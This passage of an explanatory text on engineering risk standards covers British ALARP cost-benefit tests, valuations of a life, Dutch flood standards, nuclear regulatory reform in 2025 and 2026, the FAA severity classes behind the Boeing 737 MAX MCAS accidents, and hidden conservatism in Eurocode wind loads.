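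Because HSE weighed risk and cost when it recognized the practice, an employer who follows it does not have to weigh them again. The employer still has the legal duty, though, and may have to do more if the practice covers only some of the risks on a site or if new technology has made a better standard affordable. HSE also warns its inspectors that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, and that they should not automatically require every firm to match a few unusually careful ones.

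When good practice isn't enough, as with some new technologies or chemical plants beside towns, the employer has to go further. Under the guidance for chemical sites, the employer has two questions to answer: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? By default, the employer is expected to adopt each further measure. Common sense is often enough to decide. If it isn't, the employer can do a cost-benefit analysis, but HSE will not accept one as the whole argument or as a reason to fall below good practice.

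If several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk. HSE says that the law prevents it from accepting a "less protected but significantly cheaper option". Jiang and colleagues' design system searches for the cheapest design that passes, whereas ALARP requires a British employer to look for the lowest risk achievable without a grossly disproportionate cost.

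### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill two people. An automatic shutdown system would remove 90% of that chance, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The expected number of deaths averted is

0.9 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × 2 × 25 = 0.0045

To compare this with a cost, the analyst multiplies it by the *value of preventing a fatality*, the amount the government assigns to small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008. The Department for Transport, which maintains the figure, raises it as prices and incomes rise, and it is now well over £2 million. At £2.4 million, the shutdown system is worth £10,800.

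The *disproportion factor* is the number of times larger than the benefit a cost must be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. It makes a great deal of difference here:

| Disproportion factor | Cost above which the owner may refuse the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | £10,800 |
| 3 | £32,400 |
| 10 | £108,000 |

If the system costs £60,000, the owner may refuse it under a factor of 1 or 3 and must install it under a factor of 10. But neither Parliament nor the courts have defined "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. Its inspectors use rules of thumb. For nuclear sites, they start from the factors HSE submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

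HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, sets the factor at 1 or 2 at least near the broadly acceptable region and "at least 10" at the edge of the unacceptable one, and leaves values in between to professional judgment. The same HSE division issued the guidance for chemical sites, which also mentioned 10, but as a suggested maximum.

In the example, the factor also depends on who would die. If the victims would be two workers who are always on site, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is well inside the tolerable region for workers. By the Sizewell figures the factor is at most 3, so the owner may refuse the £60,000 system. If the victims would be two neighbors, their risk is at the limit for the public, so the factor is about 10 and the owner has to pay for the system.

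The rest of the calculation is less exact than it looks. HSE discounts future safety benefits by an effective 1.5% a year, which makes 25 years count as about 21 and lowers the benefit to roughly £9,000. The estimated chance of an accident is a bigger problem, because HSE warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the undiscounted benefit is £108,000, and the owner would have to install the system even with a disproportion factor of 1. HSE gives this imprecision as one reason to lean toward safety.

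### The price of a life

The value of preventing a fatality adds up what many people would each pay for a little more safety. It is not meant to measure what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay £24 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.4 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

British transport officials once based their value for preventing a death mainly on the output the economy loses when someone dies. In 1988 they switched to what people would pay to reduce their risk and adopted £500,000, a cautious choice given the survey evidence of the time. A team including the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes checked the figure with a new survey in 1997 (Carthy, Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 1999). Few people can say sensibly what they would pay to reduce a risk from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000,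 so the team asked in two steps and chained the answers together.

In simplified form, the team first asked people what they would pay to avoid a certain injury, say £10,000. It then asked them to imagine having the injury and being offered a treatment that would either cure them completely or kill them, and how high the chance of death could be before they refused it. Someone who would accept up to 1% treats a 1% chance of death as about as bad as the injury. Death is then a hundred times as bad, so avoiding it is valued at £10,000 × 100, or £1 million. The team's results were broadly in line with the figure already in use, and the government kept it.

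Philip Thomas, an engineer and professor of risk management, and his colleague Vaughan criticised the survey in 2015. They argued that 167 people were too few to represent the whole country and that the chaining method was invalid. Members of the survey team defended their work in the same journal, and the two sides still disagreed after further exchanges. The example shows the weakness of chaining. A respondent who says 0.5% instead of 1% doubles the value of a life, and it is hard to believe that many people know their preferences that precisely. But officials had adopted their figure nine years before the survey, so it never rested on those 167 people alone.

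Thomas's alternative, the *J-value*, does without such questions. It uses an index of the quality of life, which in its simplest form is

*Q* = *G*^(1−ε) × *X*

*G* is average income, *X* is the number of years a person can expect to live, and ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A safety measure adds a little to *X* and takes a little from *G*. The most that people should pay each year is the amount that leaves *Q* unchanged:

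*δG* = *G* × *δX* ÷ ((1 − ε) × *X*)

J is the actual yearly cost per person divided by this maximum, and spending with a J above 1 makes people worse off. For someone with an income of £35,000, 40 years to live and an ε of 0.9, one extra day of life expectancy is worth about £24 a year.

Thomas estimates ε from economic behavior, which avoids asking people about imaginary injuries. But the answer is very sensitive to ε. With an ε of 0.8, the same day is worth only £12 a year. The index also assumes that only income and length of life matter, which excludes dread, fairness and whether anyone agreed to the risk. HSE makes some allowance for dread by doubling the value of preventing a fatality for deaths from cancer.

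Thomas concludes that the official value of a life is several times too low. That conclusion does not always lead to more spending on safety, because the J-value counts years of life instead of deaths. Thomas and colleagues used it in 2017 to argue that the long-term relocation of people after the Fukushima nuclear accident was unjustified, because the radiation would have shortened their lives by too little on average.

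### Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands faced the same choice after a flood in 1953 that killed more than 1,800 people, and there the calculation came first. In 1956 the mathematician David van Dantzig asked how high a sea dike should be. Each extra meter costs *k*. The yearly probability of a flood, *p*, falls exponentially with height at a rate α, and each flood causes a loss *W*. With a discount rate of δ, all future losses together are worth *pW*/δ today. The dike is high enough when one more meter would cost as much as it saves, so *k* = α*pW*/δ, and the best probability is

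*p* = *k*δ / (α*W*)

This is the same formula Vrouwenvelder uses to find the probability of failure that minimizes total cost, applied to a dike instead of a building. If each extra meter of height costs 40 million euros, δ is 2%, α is 3 per meter and a flood would cost 20 billion euros, the best *p* is about 1 in 75,000.

For the most populated part of Holland, the calculation gave about 1 in 125,000 a year. The government instead followed its advisory Delta Committee, which recommended that the dikes withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a dike does not necessarily fail once the water passes its design level. Still, the Dutch had a round number in a public standard, and a dike that met it counted as high enough. Current Dutch standards, in force since 2017, set a probability of flooding for each stretch of dike.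 They combine cost-benefit analysis with a guarantee that nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000. Britain has no such fixed level at which a nuclear power station counts as safe enough, and this has become a political issue.

### The reform debate of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the British government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, how to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. Its report, published that November, made 47 recommendations. On ALARP, Fingleton argues that companies and regulators have focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so the principle sometimes works as a ratchet.

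HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. For radiation, regulators assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, however small the dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, which ONR uses as its target for people living near a nuclear site. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

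ONR describes the target as the level below which its inspectors should not spend time seeking further reductions. Fingleton replies that companies treat it as a requirement. Regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. That supports the charge that each improvement becomes the new standard. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence because, like Starr's method, it treats living with a risk as accepting it. People in Cornwall receive about 8.3 mSv a year because of radon gas in the ground, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it, or to more from a power station.

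Fingleton also describes Hitachi-GE's effort to get British approval for a reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The company added expensive filters to the ventilation, which cut exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the limit for the public, each person's yearly risk fell by about 1 in 200 million. If 1,000 neighbors benefited for 60 years, the filters would be worth only about £14,000, even with the doubled value for cancer deaths and a disproportion factor of 10. Existing law would therefore almost certainly have let the company refuse them. The fault seems to lie more with people who did not do the calculation, or did not dare to rely on it, than with the test. This fits Fingleton's findings that companies make most ALARP arguments in words and that many would rather pay for another safety feature than argue with the regulator.

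The Taskforce nevertheless wanted to change the test. It found the case law inconsistent. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers whose hearing was damaged by factory noise, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. Fingleton recommended regulations under the 1974 Act that would make proportionality the only test, taking into account whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. Ministers, instead of regulators, would define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, and regulators would presume that any risk in the broadly acceptable region is already ALARP. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that a change to the test would matter far beyond nuclear power.

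The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was more cautious on this point. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, whereas Fingleton had wanted to replace it. They planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. An expert panel was to report by June on what "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" should mean for nuclear sites. Ministers called the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative but said they would not revise HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

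Progress since then has been uneven. In May the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, which 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) describes as the biggest proposed overhaul of British nuclear regulation in decades. ONR consulted from July to September on revising the principles its inspectors use, and the final version should appear in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). In September ONR told ministers that it had issued new guidance to make safety arguments clearer and more proportionate, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports. ONR also has a new policy on good practice, which stresses that good practice is a regulator's concept and that the law does not prescribe it. But at the end of September the Centre for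 British Progress found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had seen significant progress and that some clarifications of how risk is defined were more than 90 days overdue, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

Critics doubt the government's whole direction. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, a legal commentary from 39 Essex Chambers, objects that if ministers treat caution as inefficiency, they move the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It also questions how far ministers may steer a regulator that Parliament made independent. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), reposted by nuclear-news. They argue that the government plays down safety risks, never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and is partly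 trying to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. Those alternatives matter for ALARP too, because the cost of a safety measure looks different if the electricity could be produced another way.

The United States is considering a much bigger change. Its radiation rules have long included a parallel principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires nuclear companies to reduce doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. After President Trump ordered a reform of nuclear regulation in May 2025, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory argued for abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limits (American Nuclear Society, *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits*). In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule that would eliminate the principle and let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances.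 A company that kept doses within the limits would no longer have to consider whether it could reasonably reduce them further. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thought ALARA was a fair idea but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter precautions, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable.

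## Aircraft system safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

British employers have to weigh a safety measure against its cost, whereas an aircraft manufacturer certifying a new system grades how bad each possible failure would be. The grade determines how rare that failure must be. People assign these grades by judgment, even though the required probabilities look precise. For one system on the Boeing 737 MAX, the grade depended on how fast a surprised pilot would react.

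### Severity and probability

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. Under Section 25.1309 of its regulations, which covers equipment and systems, the manufacturer has to identify each *failure condition*, an effect on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures. For example, losing every airspeed display is a failure condition, whether the cause is a blocked tube or a failed power supply.

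The agency's current guidance on the rule, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions that affect safety into four classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | A review of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | About 10⁻⁵ | A review plus a good service record, or a qualitative assessment |
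| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | A detailed safety analysis |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A detailed safety analysis |

A probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour is one failure in 100,000 hours of flight, and each step up in class makes the limit 100 times stricter. The limits are only orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability two or three times the limit because data on component failure rates are seldom precise.

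The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure condition. The designer has to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and show that the airplane survives.

Engineers can calculate the probability of a failure, but they have to use judgment to classify its severity. The FAA describes the work of identifying and classifying failure conditions as "necessarily qualitative". Its first circular on the subject, *AC 25.1309-1* of 1982, based the final decision on the technical judgment of the agency's own pilots and engineers, with calculation as an aid. The classes are also defined partly by a failure's effect on the crew, so whoever assigns them has to predict how pilots will behave. A failure is major if it gives the crew a lot more to do, and hazardous if it gives them so much to do that nobody can rely on them to do it properly.

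### The origin of 10⁻⁹

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials reached it in a few steps, which the FAA recounts in an appendix to its guidance:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | A rounded estimate of the accident rate at the time |
| About a tenth of them come from the airplane's systems | 10⁻⁷ per hour | A rough estimate |
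| A new design should do no worse than this | 10⁻⁷ per hour as a limit | A value judgment |
| An airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions | 100 shares | An assumption |
| Each condition gets an equal share | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Convenience |

The first two steps describe what was happening to real airplanes, but the third is a decision about how safe new airplanes should be. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, defends that decision by saying that a higher probability would not seem reasonable. The British limit on risks to workers rests on much the same reasoning.

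The number 100 has the weakest support. Officials needed it because nobody could tell whether an airplane met the overall limit of 10⁻⁷ without analyzing all its systems together, which was impractical. With a fixed share for each failure condition, engineers could check one system at a time. The European text describes the figure as "arbitrarily" assumed. If an airplane had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million flight hours, the same rate the British started with for accidents from all causes. In practice, many conditions are probably well below the limit, so the real total could be much lower.

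The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because airplanes designed with them have been acceptably safe in service. This is bootstrapping again, and the good record reflects all the practices used with the numbers, including the ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA seems aware of this, since it denies that the numbers are goals for the accident rate and will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

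### Why tests cannot confirm 10⁻⁹

A single system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before failing.

A test without any failures would have to run even longer to be convincing. The chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), where λ is the failure rate. If the true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of seeing none in three billion hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours.

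In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether software engineers could get around the problem. Their example uses a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is stricter than the FAA's limit. Even with ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

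They also considered *reliability growth models*, which predict how reliable a program will become from how quickly its failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers fixed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after they had fixed 23. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause one.

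For hardware, engineers avoid the problem by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a test of 100 sensors should produce a failure in about six weeks. If an airplane has two such sensors and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If ice can block both sensors at once, their failures are not independent, and the true probability may be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

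Software is harder because it doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start, in every copy. Some designers have separate teams write different versions of the same program, but Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that the versions would fail independently. For complex systems the FAA relies instead on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing down what a system must do and checking the design against it, which doesn't produce a failure probability. The severity class determines how strict the process has to be, so a mistake in the class also affects how thoroughly people look for other mistakes.

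### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. It has larger engines than the previous generation, and in some conditions at a high *angle of attack*, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

Boeing responded with both aerodynamic changes and software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, finds that without such help the MAX might have failed the FAA's requirements for handling at high speed.

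MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds. During flight tests, Boeing found that the airplane also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. A tail surface produces less force at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move further. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

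The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

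### The two accidents

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high compared with the right one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and they corrected it, a cycle that repeated more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few movements, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

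A different crew had faced the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. They noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, cut the power to its motor and completed the flight by moving the stabilizer by hand with a wheel in the cockpit.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to cut power to the motor and leave it off. The airplane kept flying with the same software, and pilots were expected to handle a sensor failure themselves.

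On March 10, 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew then apparently cut the power to the motor, as the manual now required. But they had not yet brought the stabilizer back to its proper position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. Without the motor, pilots have to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as an airplane flies faster and further out of balance. About half a minute before the crash, the motor had power again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

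### How Boeing classified the failure

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It told the NTSB that, following FAA guidance, it had assumed that

- pilots would easily recognize the movement and could counteract it with the normal controls
- they would not need exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column
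- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognize a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to treat these four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots will respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move only 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

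The team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects nothing to go wrong. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer to respond than the time assumed in the guidance, even to events they expected. The three-second figure was already in FAA guidance in 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

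The classification allowed about one unintended activation in every 100,000 flight hours, and it allowed a single failure to cause one. If Boeing had classified the same event as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited a design that let one faulty sensor trigger it, even if the sensor was extremely reliable.

The hazard class also reduced the testing. According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirlineRatings, Boeing did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated activations because of it. Boeing gave the NTSB a somewhat different account, saying that pilots had used a simulator to try an activation up to the system's maximum authority, and that they reassessed the hazard after the 2016 change and kept the same class.

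The simulator tests left out most of what the crews later faced. Boeing's engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had one fairly obvious problem to solve, without a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings to distract them.

Boeing also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would bring the stabilizer back each time. If they didn't, two activations would move it 5 degrees. The team found no safety analysis of any software version later than the one that worked only at high speed. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and had seen no need to revise the analysis when it extended the software to low speeds.

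For some less common flight conditions, Boeing did use the hazardous class, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The team found that the calculation included a 1 in 1,000 chance of the airplane being in those conditions, so the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The team thought the FAA had meant the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

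The major classification required pilots to cope with a false activation almost every time. Suppose false activations happen at the class's limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. For the resulting crashes to be as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than 1 crew in 10,000 can fail to cope. Nobody had to state or defend that figure, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. On the three flights described by the NTSB, two crews lost the airplane. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with 1 in 10,000.

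### Was the rule wrong?

In its final report of September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken.

The best evidence for this view comes from the rules for updating an old design, which limited the review to the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they were outside the review, although a fault in one could now move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine parts that affect a change. It also called the FAA's guidance on safety assessments "geriatric" because the agency had not acted on updates an advisory group proposed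 in 2001.

But the probability limits themselves don't seem to have been the problem. Boeing had not classified an MCAS failure as catastrophic, so a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ for catastrophic failures would have made no difference. If Boeing had classified it that way, the existing rule would have prohibited the design.

There is also a good case that Boeing and the FAA misapplied the rules. Boeing instructed its engineers to try to remove a hazard, or design protection against it, before relying on pilots, but with MCAS they relied on pilots first. Boeing did not check MCAS against the FAA's separate rule on whether crews can use a system safely. It also spread the description of MCAS over several documents, and someone removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual.

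The FAA was poorly placed to notice this. It had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, eventually including approval of safety documents related to MCAS. The FAA office supervising the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the findings showed Boeing had withheld key information. The team's own wording is milder and places more emphasis on how scattered the information was.

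Even with everything about MCAS gathered into one document, an analyst who assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds could still have classified the failure as major. The mistaken assumption about pilots therefore seems to be the most direct explanation for the classification. The rule left this assumption to judgment, FAA guidance supplied a convenient value for it, and the way Boeing and the FAA worked made it unlikely that anyone would question it.

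Boeing had some reason to question the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and described the result as catastrophic. One slow response doesn't prove that the average pilot would be slow, but it does mean that a safety case that depends on every airline crew reacting within four seconds needs much better evidence than Boeing had.

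Boeing said in its defense that it had followed FAA guidance and used the same assumptions for all its models. As far as the NTSB could tell, this was true, so it asked the FAA to examine other manufacturers' airplanes too. When the Indonesian report came out, Boeing said it was changing the MAX so that the same flight control conditions could never recur, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. In its own review of the airplane, the FAA listed the single sensor and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues to resolve.

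### Changes since the accidents

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by much. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. These changes would have been sensible under any severity class, and they make the airplane depend much less on the pilots responding quickly.

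Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month later. It instructed the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how their systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond to those failures. It also required airliners certified after the end of 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

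The FAA proposed a new version of rule 25.1309 in *System Safety Assessments* (December 2022) and adopted it in August 2024. The rule now includes the hazardous class, which European regulators had long used. Much of the rest concerns *latent failures*, which stay hidden until something else breaks. Suppose a backup valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck without anyone knowing. To keep the chance of both valves failing at or below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the main valve may fail no more than once in a million hours. The manufacturer must first try to eliminate latent failures and then limit how long the rest can last.

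This closes a gap, but it would have done little about MCAS. The faulty sensors caused trouble on the same flight, with plenty of warnings, rather than staying hidden until a second failure.

The guidance issued with the new rule is more relevant. The FAA now expects manufacturers to check that a warning appears, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. Relying on the crew does not make up for a poorly designed system. The FAA also warns that crews may perform differently when several things fail at once.

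These changes answer some of the NTSB's criticism. The NTSB had also asked, more ambitiously, for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The 2024 guidance still says that it isn't feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge that the crew will recognize a failure and won't be overloaded, the manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly.

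## The unstated safety margin in European wind-load rules

Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on an assumption about pilots that was too optimistic. Structural codes contain many assumptions that are too cautious, such as wind pressures that are too high for most of the places they cover. These make buildings safer than the stated safety factors suggest. But hardly anyone has measured how much safer, so a designer can remove the extra margin without noticing.

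### A margin outside the factors

A designer can see two sources of safety in the Eurocodes, the structural codes that European countries share. The nominal values are cautious (for example, a wind that blows only about once in 50 years), and the partial factors add a further margin. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, describe a third. Engineers calculate loads and strengths with simplified models, and code writers often chose conservative parameters for those models. On average, the models therefore overestimate loads or underestimate strengths. The resulting margin is hidden safety, as in the elastic design of Galambos's steel beam.

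Calibration to older codes carried hidden safety from one code to the next. If engineers use the same models under both codes, the committee doesn't need to know how much of the safety comes from the models, and according to Teichgräber and colleagues, past calibrations did not explicitly consider that share. Such calibration works until someone replaces a standard model with a more accurate one and keeps the old factors. Engineers increasingly do this with wind tunnels, on-site measurements and computer simulations of airflow.

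In his thesis, Teichgräber also tries to define the unstated margin formally, by comparing two failure probabilities for the same structure, one calculated with the code's assumptions about loads and strengths and the other with their true variation. The difference depends on the structure as well as the model, so the same wind model can be very conservative for one building and not at all conservative for another.

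### The four parts of a wind load

Under the Eurocode, the nominal wind load is a product of four numbers:

wind load = basic pressure × exposure × shape × structural response

The *basic pressure* comes from the wind speed that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, averaged over ten minutes at a height of ten meters above open country. Pressure rises with the square of speed, and a wind of 25 meters per second exerts about 390 newtons per square meter. National maps give one value for each zone of a country, although the wind varies within the zone.

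Teichgräber and colleagues checked the German map against records from 265 weather stations, each with at least 20 years of data. They estimated the 50-year pressure at each station and divided it by the map's value. The ratio averaged 0.82, so the estimated pressure was typically well below the official one, but the ratio varied widely between stations. For their study, they used an average of 0.8 and a coefficient of variation of 0.30, the top of the range that the wind engineer Alan Davenport suggested in 1989. With those figures, the map would still be too low in about 18% of places.

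The *exposure coefficient* adjusts the pressure for the height of the building and the roughness of the land around it. In Davenport's figures, its true value averages 0.8 of the code's. The *force coefficient* accounts for the building's shape, and its true value averages 0.9 of the code's. Measurements on a model of a tall building broadly supported this second ratio.

The *structural factor* accounts for two effects. A gust does not hit the whole surface of a building at once, which reduces the load, but turbulence can make the building vibrate at its natural frequency, which increases it. The team assumed that the code gets this factor right on average.

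| Component | Average true value ÷ code value | Variation of this ratio under the code | Variation with site data and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pressure | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Exposure | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Shape | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Structural response | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the four errors are independent, their averages multiply to about 0.58, so the true 50-year wind load on a typical building would be little more than half the load the code requires the designer to assume. The designer then multiplies the assumed load by the partial factor of 1.5, which widens the gap.

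### Why a better model can make buildings less safe

Suppose a designer replaces all four standard values with results from the site's wind records and from wind-tunnel tests on a scale model. Teichgräber and colleagues assumed that these methods are right on average and vary less from case to case. Replacing the standard values then affects safety in two opposite ways.

The better model lowers the combined coefficient of variation of the four components from about 0.43 to 0.21, so far fewer buildings get a load estimate that is badly wrong. Buildings would be safer if nothing else changed.

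But the better model also removes the standard rules' tendency to overestimate the load, so the average ratio of true to calculated load rises from 0.58 to 1.0. The true 50-year load exceeds the calculated one in only about 6% of cases under the standard rules, but in nearly half with the better model, as expected of an unbiased estimate. The factor of 1.5 covers most of these underestimates. But the share of buildings whose true 50-year load is more than 1.5 times the calculated one still rises from about 0.6% to 2.1%, because the loss of caution outweighs the reduction in uncertainty.

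### The results of the wind study

Teichgräber and colleagues tested this on a range of typical designs. They covered six material properties, including the strength of structural steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and weighted them by how common they are. Wind made up between 10% and 80% of the load. For each case, they worked out the strength that the code would require with the standard wind model and with the better one, and assumed that the designer provided exactly that much. They then calculated the yearly probability of failure for both designs. They also replaced the components one at a time:

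| Component replaced | Required strength, relative to standard | Failure probability, relative to standard | Extra factor that restores the original safety | Required strength with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural response | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
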